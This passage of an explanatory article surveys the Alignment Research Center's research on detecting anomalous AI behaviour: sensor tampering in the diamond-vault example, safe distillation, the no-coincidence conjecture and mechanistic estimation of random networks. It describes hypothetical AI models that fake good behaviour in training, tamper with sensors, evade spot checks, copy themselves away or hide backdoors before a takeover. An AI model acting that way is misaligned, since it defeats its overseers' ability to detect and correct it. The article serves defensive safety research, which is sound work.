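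Suppose the robber takes the diamond, feeds a false picture to the camera and puts a weight on the plate. The explanation has to include both manipulations, but it doesn't have to include their combined effect. If each sensor wrongly reports a diamond in one out of a thousand cases where the diamond is missing, and the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong in one out of a million such cases. An explanation that excludes this combination still accounts for all but about a millionth of the trusted joint reports. The defender can therefore leave the combination out, so the new joint report is unexplained and the detector flags it.

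Xu admitted that it sounds absurd to explain each report without explaining both together. The rule needs a type of explanation that doesn't automatically include every logical consequence of its parts. Cumulant propagation may be suitable because it has separate terms for the average of each report and the covariance between the reports. A defender could keep the terms for how tampering affects each sensor and drop the term for how it makes the sensors agree.

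In another of Xu's examples, an AI controls five levers, and each costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. An AI seeking the cheapest way to get both reports would pull the last two levers for two dollars rather than build the wall for three. The two-sensor rule should reject this plan and accept building the wall.

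### When the tampering has a common cause

Filan asked whether both false reports might have a single cause: the AI wanted the sensors to report a diamond. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so the explanation would also have to include how the AI manipulated each sensor, and the defender could then drop the combination. But he agreed that "the AI wanted it" might be a valid explanation in some sense, and said he was confused about this part.

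The rule is most convincing when each sensor has to be tampered with separately. ARC suggests testing detectors in a grid world with two cameras that record colours and a plate that measures weight. A robot can cheat by pushing diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. If a single rock on the plate had both the right colour and the right weight, the readings would share a cause. The detector might then need an explanation for why the object stayed in place, as with the perfect replica.

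A similar problem arises when the sensors are people. If two people judge an AI's work by reading the same summary, the summary is a common cause of their judgements, whether or not it is accurate. A misleading summary could pass because it affects both readers in the usual way. To catch it, the defender would need sensors whose common cause is the work itself rather than a summary of it. In ARC's 2026 overview, a researcher describes separating "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good" as a real technical problem. The researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda to be the wider question of what a model should be aligned to.

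Improving the sensors can also change how they agree. Filan's examples include an AI that helps human observers concentrate or talk to each other. Xu proposes making such changes gradually. If people added a sixth camera to an existing five, the detector would ignore it until they had a new trusted set that included it. They could check that set with the first five cameras.

ARC mostly set aside the two-sensor rule until it had a better account of explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of what causes observed patterns. He says ARC hasn't developed the idea much recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main difficulty.

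A statistical detector can't use the two-sensor rule in this form. It can learn that the camera and the plate usually agree, but successful tampering makes them agree too. Applying the rule requires knowing what caused the agreement.

### When the motive stays the same

A detector could also miss a betrayal because the model's motive never changed. Suppose a model wants power and behaves well in training because this keeps it in use, then betrays its owners once that becomes a better way to gain power. The former ARC researcher argues that the model has the same reason in both cases. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to allow new defences may also cover the betrayal, while a narrow one brings back the false alarms.

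In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated. An AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned, so a trusted set that contains only good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives.

Christiano replies that different mechanisms drive the variation in the model's outputs before and after the betrayal. Supporters of explanation-based detection add that a desire for power alone doesn't explain any particular output, so the explanation must also include why the model expected that output to help it gain power. During training, part of the reason is the model's belief that an attempted takeover would fail. A change in that belief should then count as an anomaly, like the changed result of the date check on day 50.

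ARC expects the same argument to apply to a model with an innocent motive. Suppose a model tries to predict what it will see, but suspects that it is in a simulation designed to influence models like it. It predicts normally until a critical moment, when it concludes that the simulators are likely to introduce an error and changes its prediction accordingly. ARC would still count this change as a mechanistic anomaly, even though the model was trying to predict accurately throughout.

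This reply is weaker if the trusted set already contains some subversion. The former ARC researcher thinks it may be impossible to collect a set that is diverse enough but contains no small, invisible acts against the owners. The detection rule can still work if there are only a few. But if they make up more than $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases, every plausibly good sub-explanation has to include at least part of the mechanism behind them, and the rule may not flag the later betrayal.

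Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might already influence the trusted outputs, and he imagined a model that had read ARC's post on anomaly detection. Such a model could deliberately use its strategic reasoning to choose between equally good wordings in many trusted cases. Christiano's answer to Varma covers a decision that always comes out the same way, but it doesn't clearly cover one that the model varies on purpose. The detector might still work if the explanation separated the reasoning about wording from the reasoning about betrayal. The result therefore again depends on which parts of an explanation the defender can drop.

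The AI's motive matters less when the detector is only looking for tampering. If the diamond was in the vault in every trusted case, it appeared on camera because it was there, even if the AI was guarding it for a bad reason. Xu suggests that the defender could also start with a randomly initialised policy, which can't coordinate an attack on the sensors, and check whether the diamond appears for the same reason under later policies. He says that it is complicated to establish that the trusted set is clean, and that he doesn't fully understand how it would work.

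But a model that is about to take over may not need to tamper with anything if nobody can stop it by the time the sensors show what happened. By design, the two-sensor rule also doesn't test why the diamond is safe. A model could guard the diamond faithfully while copying itself to another computer, and the rule would not flag the sensors' readings. A defender who wants to allow new defences but catch betrayal therefore needs another check on the model's decisions.

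Statistical detectors don't use reasons, so they don't have to determine whether two actions have the same motive. They may catch the betrayal if the model's new belief produces unusual activations and miss it otherwise. A contaminated trusted set is a problem for them too, because subversive activity in it becomes part of the detector's baseline for typical behavior.

### Breaking a plan into pieces

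ARC has also considered detecting sensor tampering by its fragility. If someone removes part of an honest plan to protect the diamond, a robber may steal it, but both sensors should still show that it is gone. Removing part of a tampering plan may leave one sensor showing a diamond and the other showing none.

In Xu's lever example, pulling only some of the levers distinguishes the wall from tampering. If only two of the three wall levers are pulled, no wall goes up, the robber takes the diamond, and neither sensor detects the diamond, but if only one of the two tampering levers is pulled, the sensors disagree. A defender could therefore use a predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and flag the plan if any part would make the sensors disagree.

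The former ARC researcher calls this a clever idea but has four objections. The most basic is that nobody knows how to do it with heuristic explanations. A defender can already delete parts of a plan at random or add noise to the model's activations and look for signs of tampering. He considers such experiments promising, but they require neither an explanation of the model nor a distribution fitted to normal activations, so a defender could combine them with either kind of detector.

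Checking every subset of a plan's actions also takes too long, since a plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion. He is less worried about this problem because a good search method may find a revealing subset without trying them all.

His third objection is that an AI might delegate the tampering by hiring people or building another AI to do it. The cameras would then agree whether or not the defender removes the hiring, because without it nobody tampers, and with it the hired people tamper with every camera. A possible answer is to remove parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hired people will tamper with one particular camera. But the explanation of an honest plan also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and he doesn't know what the cameras would show if the defender removed that fact.

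Finally, the method can flag an honest AI that is defending the sensors. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and make the cameras show it still in place, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If the defender removes the protection for the diamond and one camera, the camera that is still protected shows an empty vault while the other shows a diamond. The sensors disagree even though the AI did nothing wrong. According to the former researcher, ARC accepts this as a weakness and has no solution.

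### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

ARC often studies an easier version of the problem, called safe distillation, to avoid arguments about what counts as a bad reason. In this version, a trusted model $T$ is slow because it reasons at length. Developers train a faster model $U$ to give the same answers, but $U$ may be behaving well only until training ends. The task is to detect when $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would give, in about the time it takes to run $U$.

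This gives a clear definition of an anomaly. The detector should not flag $U$ for using nanobots to protect the diamond if $T$ would also use them, but it should flag $U$ for hiding a theft that $T$ would report. This problem may be solvable in principle, because $U$ learned to predict $T$'s answers during training and may still contain the information needed to do so.

The former ARC researcher doubts that having $T$ helps much in building the detector. The rough plan is to find parts of $U$ that play the same role as parts of $T$, then use them to work out what $T$ would have answered. But two models can give the same answers without working in similar ways. $T$ might play chess by searching through every continuation, which takes exponential time, while $U$ recognises good moves without searching that way. He can't imagine matching $U$'s activations to steps in the exhaustive search, or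 using that match to notice when $U$ deliberately plays a bad move.

He sees the same difficulty in more realistic cases. For example, $T$ might write out a long chain of reasoning while $U$ answers in a single pass. If the models can also search the web or ask people for help, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about what websites contain and how people respond, not just mathematical facts about the two networks. He concludes that the defender would have to detect anomalies from examples of normal behaviour, as in the original problem.

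A statistical detector doesn't need to match the parts of the two models, but it gains little from $T$. The defender can run $T$ on past cases to confirm that $U$ answered correctly, which makes the trusted set more reliable. But if $U$ never misbehaved in those cases, they don't show what its activations will look like when it does. The defender could also use $T$ to check a random 1% of cases after deployment. This would eventually expose a model that often gave bad answers, but a model that waited for one opportunity to misbehave would have a 99% chance of avoiding the check.

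## Whether explanations can be found for trained networks

The detection rule assumes that the defender already has an explanation $\pi$ of the model's normal behaviour. An adequate explanation must therefore exist for every model, including one that an attacker has built, and the defender must be able to find it with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC has conjectures about both requirements, but its main results so far are for untrained networks with random weights.

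### Coincidences and reasons

Mathematicians widely believe that all ten digits are equally common in the decimal expansion of $\pi$, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers attributes this belief to a no-coincidence principle. There is no sign of a reason for some digits to be more common than others, and it would be an outrageous coincidence if they were more common for no reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version of this principle for circuits.

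Under the principle, a reason exists, but it may fall short of a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for the bias, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

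The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose such a circuit has 30 input and 30 output bits. About a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs looked random, about 1,024 of those inputs would give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none would is about one in $10^{445}$, so if none does, there is presumably a reason.

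The computational no-coincidence conjecture covers circuits with $3n$ bits. It claims that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$ that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation $\pi$, such that:

- if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept the circuit
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept

The first condition has no exceptions, so it applies even to circuits that an attacker designed. The second prevents $V$ from accepting everything. $V$ may wrongly accept some circuits as long as it rejects nearly all random ones, so it doesn't have to be a proof checker. This weaker requirement makes the conjecture easier to believe, since complexity theorists generally doubt that every fact of this kind has a short proof.

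The conjecture also allows for some coincidences that happen by chance. As Jacob Hilton of ARC explains, about a thousand possibilities take 10 bits to specify, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen for no special reason. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is much less likely than the length of its description would allow.

There is little evidence either way. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits that have the property, the reason was obvious from the circuit, but reasons are easier to see in small circuits. The sceptical note *refuting NCP* argues that the principle should hold for many systems that are roughly compressible, but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. These stronger versions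 would make the conjecture more useful if it is true, but they also give sceptics more ways to refute it.

Even if the conjecture is true, the defender may not be able to find the explanation. The obfuscated circuit that defeats every efficient detector has a short explanation, which consists of the attacker's key, the stored exception and the random bits that the obfuscator used. Anyone given these could run the obfuscator again and check that it produces the same circuit. But no efficient algorithm can recover enough of this information from the circuit to recognise the trigger.

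### An explanation that can't just state the answer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) states its claim that explanations exist for neural networks as the matching sampling principle. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on $N$ random inputs, and the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that for each architecture there is an estimator that can do at least as well in about the same time, if it is given the right explanation. The explanation must be no longer than roughly the size of the weights. The estimator must also be mechanistic, so it can't assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has.

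To stop the explanation from simply stating the network's average output, ARC splits the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator has to give the average over $x$ for a context chosen at random, and the explanation can't depend on which context comes up. With $M_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$ and $\varepsilon^2$ for $1/N$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

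If the context $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible questions. An explanation the size of a trillion-parameter network could store the answers to only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to describe something the questions have in common. The requirement covers only the average context, because $c$ could itself be a program that the network runs, and an explanation written in advance can't describe every program.

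ARC believes the principle because an estimator should never do better by checking inputs blindly than by choosing what to check. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. But the circuit might use only the first ten bits and happen to return 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations.

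With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can try half the combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for sampling. Because this improvement is modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

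### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useful only if it can be found. In the version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain", a training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights, and an explaining algorithm $E$ turns the same seed into an explanation. $E$ is allowed only about as much time as $T$. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so $E$ can follow the whole training process and add to the explanation as training adds structure to the weights. If $E$ uses as much computation as $T$, producing a model with an explanation takes twice as much computation as producing the model alone. ARC considers this increase small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

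This is ARC's answer to the obfuscation theorem, because $E$ would have access to the attacker's choice of key. In a personal overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher writes that ARC considers this kind of monitoring necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary. The requirement also limits the method to developers who can monitor their own training runs, which excludes a company that downloads finished weights from someone else.

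The estimator doesn't need to be able to verify the explanation. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An algorithm that monitors the training can report that the network was selected for being unusual, but there may be no short proof of this from the weights. The estimator would have to rely on the report without verifying it. A defender therefore needs to protect the process that writes the explanation, since someone who could alter it could mislead the estimator.

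ARC doesn't yet know what such an explanation should look like, but its best guess is some form of compression. The overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a set of training examples. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, is enough to reproduce all its weights. Running that program takes as long as the original training, so a usable explanation might add longer programs that reach the same weights faster. Another known flaw is that a model might begin by applying a function to its own weights that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, in which case the structure worth compressing would be in the function's output rather than the weights.

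The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Solving some small examples would be a big success, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### From anomalies to rare catastrophes

Before 2025, ARC wanted mechanistic estimates of mathematical quantities but had no standard for judging whether a method was good enough. That year it reorganised its work around the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a method should be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Researchers can check this with a proof or an experiment, but they still have no such test for anomaly detection.

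The new goal also has its own application, called low probability estimation. Suppose a developer wants to train a model until it almost never produces catastrophic outputs, as labeled by a second model. Sampling can't measure progress once catastrophes are rare. If an explanation shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the developer can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Measuring that directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

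This plan still includes anomaly detection because a capable model might deceive the model that labels its outputs. ARC would like to explain why outputs normally receive the label "not catastrophic", and then train the capable model to avoid both catastrophes and outputs that receive this label for an unusual reason.

### Networks that have not learned anything

The clearest progress is on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate weight matrices with a simple function such as ReLU. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network on Gaussian inputs without running it. The weights are random, but the method uses each network's particular weights instead of averaging over all possible networks.

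The method is a form of cumulant propagation, and the highest order of cumulant it tracks, $K$, determines how accurate it is and how much compute it needs. Each ReLU turns simple relationships into complicated ones, so the method replaces the ReLU with a polynomial approximation and drops the small terms. This works because two neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related. Their covariance is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a network of width $n$. When $n$ is 256, this is about 0.06, and its cube is about 0.0002.

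A neuron's relationship with itself doesn't shrink in this way, so the method has to separately calculate terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider. With both in place, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$.

They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the best version reaches a given accuracy about $n$ times faster than sampling. The proof assumes polynomials in place of ReLUs, but the experiments use ReLUs, with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. To approximate the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers and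 10 to 100 times lower for four. For eight layers, the best versions had a higher squared error than sampling when $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count operations rather than running time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The advantage is larger for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output neuron's value exceeded 3 in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. An event with a probability of two in a million would almost certainly not appear in that many samples, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero. The method's typical error at such probabilities was under 30%. It beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times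 lower than one in 5,695.

This result is the closest to what a defender needs, but the probability of its rare events is easier to estimate than that of a backdoor. Outputs above 3 are in the tail of the same distribution as ordinary outputs, so the mean, the variance and a few other numbers largely determine how often they occur. A backdoor is a separate mechanism that may have almost no effect on those numbers.

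### The problem of depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with the number of hidden layers $L$ roughly as $(L/n)^K$. The error of sampling, relative to the variance, depends only on the number of samples, so it doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate must be extremely precise.

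To find better methods, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest in May 2026. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

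The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. Phase 1 kept the width and raised the depth to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. To give cumulant methods a better chance, the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers. This reduced $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' networks with four hidden layers. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when it announced Phase 2.

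Many of the strong Phase 1 entries didn't sample at random. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same fixed inputs, spread very evenly over all directions. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on a measure that combines error and computation.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. It describes one mechanistic entry that compresses the fourth-order relationships instead of tracking them all. This entry had roughly half the error of the full fourth-order method and used about 1/200 of the computation, but its error was still nearly eight times the error from using the evenly spread inputs. Other entrants combined the approaches by using cumulant estimates to correct the results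 of their runs.

In a separate experiment, jamesrahenry compared a basic mechanistic method with ordinary random sampling on networks of several sizes. At width 64, sampling overtook the mechanistic method at a depth of less than 24 layers. At width 1,024, it didn't do so until at least 48 layers. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about equal. Phase 2 should therefore favour mechanistic methods over ordinary sampling, though they will also have to beat the evenly spread inputs.

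For a defender, these methods differ in their assumptions as well as their speed. Testing a network on evenly spread inputs still means assuming that it behaves similarly on inputs nobody has tried. That assumption is reasonable for a random network, but a backdoor violates it. A mechanistic method that came second in the contest could therefore still be the better starting point for finding rare behaviour.

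This work has not yet produced a detector for trained models. A random network has no learned behaviour to explain and no second mechanism to find. In a trained network, a few particular high-order relationships can matter a great deal, and a method that tracks only low-order ones will miss them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step to identify which relationships have become important.

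ARC has started with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. By late 2025 it believed that an explanation could record the information needed about those weights and that an algorithm could learn it alongside training. It had only partly solved how to calculate the average output from that information. Wu and colleagues used their own method to train a small network to imitate another. The method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees no longer apply once the weights stop being random.

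### Facts that are not in the weights

Even a perfect account of a model's weights would not explain why the model does well in the world. A language model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" is right because of how people write, and no analysis of the network can derive that. This is one of the main objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) by David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who raised the nanobot example. He argues that explaining real behaviour requires accepting some regularities as brute facts.

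It is hard to decide which facts an explanation may include without a reason. If "Obama follows Barack" is allowed, "the model behaves well when people ask it to" might be allowed too. That would fit the trusted set just as well, but it would hide the mechanism that a defender most needs to see. A model that pretends to be cooperative would then have the same explanation as one that really is. Matolcsi thinks the search would need some way of directing its limited capacity to the things that matter, and that nobody knows how to provide one. The problem grows when a model uses the internet or other tools, because the reasons for its success then include facts about those tools.

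Generating the inputs artificially doesn't remove the problem. A defender could define the input distribution as the output of another neural network fed random numbers, which would make the question purely mathematical. But that network would have learned from real data, so the defender would have to explain it too.

ARC replied in 2026 that its position had changed. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC was prepared to treat some facts about computation as brute facts, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should predict how much less often a chess model beats a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than one could by playing out a number of games. Only facts about data from an unknown source may go unexplained.

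ARC chooses among those facts by preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and is represented by a tiny part of the model's weights, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. An explanation built from simple facts would have to derive the good behaviour from those facts and the weights. ARC also no longer thinks that the explanation has to divide its limited capacity among many unimportant details of the computation, since the estimator can compute those when needed. ARC concedes that a similar choice remains about which facts of the data to learn, and hopes to learn roughly the ones that the model has learned.

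This makes the agenda easier to test, because ARC can no longer blame a failure on a brute fact when the system is purely computational. It also makes the agenda more ambitious, and nobody has yet produced an estimate like the one about the queen. Another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

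In its overview, ARC defends learning those regularities from samples, even though the analysis of the model has to be mechanistic. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. If the inputs follow a Gaussian with an unknown mean, for instance, the defender can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output from the weights. This argument is weaker when an attacker has slipped examples into the data, because the attacker chose those examples to deceive. ARC has spent very little time on real data, and expects the problem to become clearer once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.
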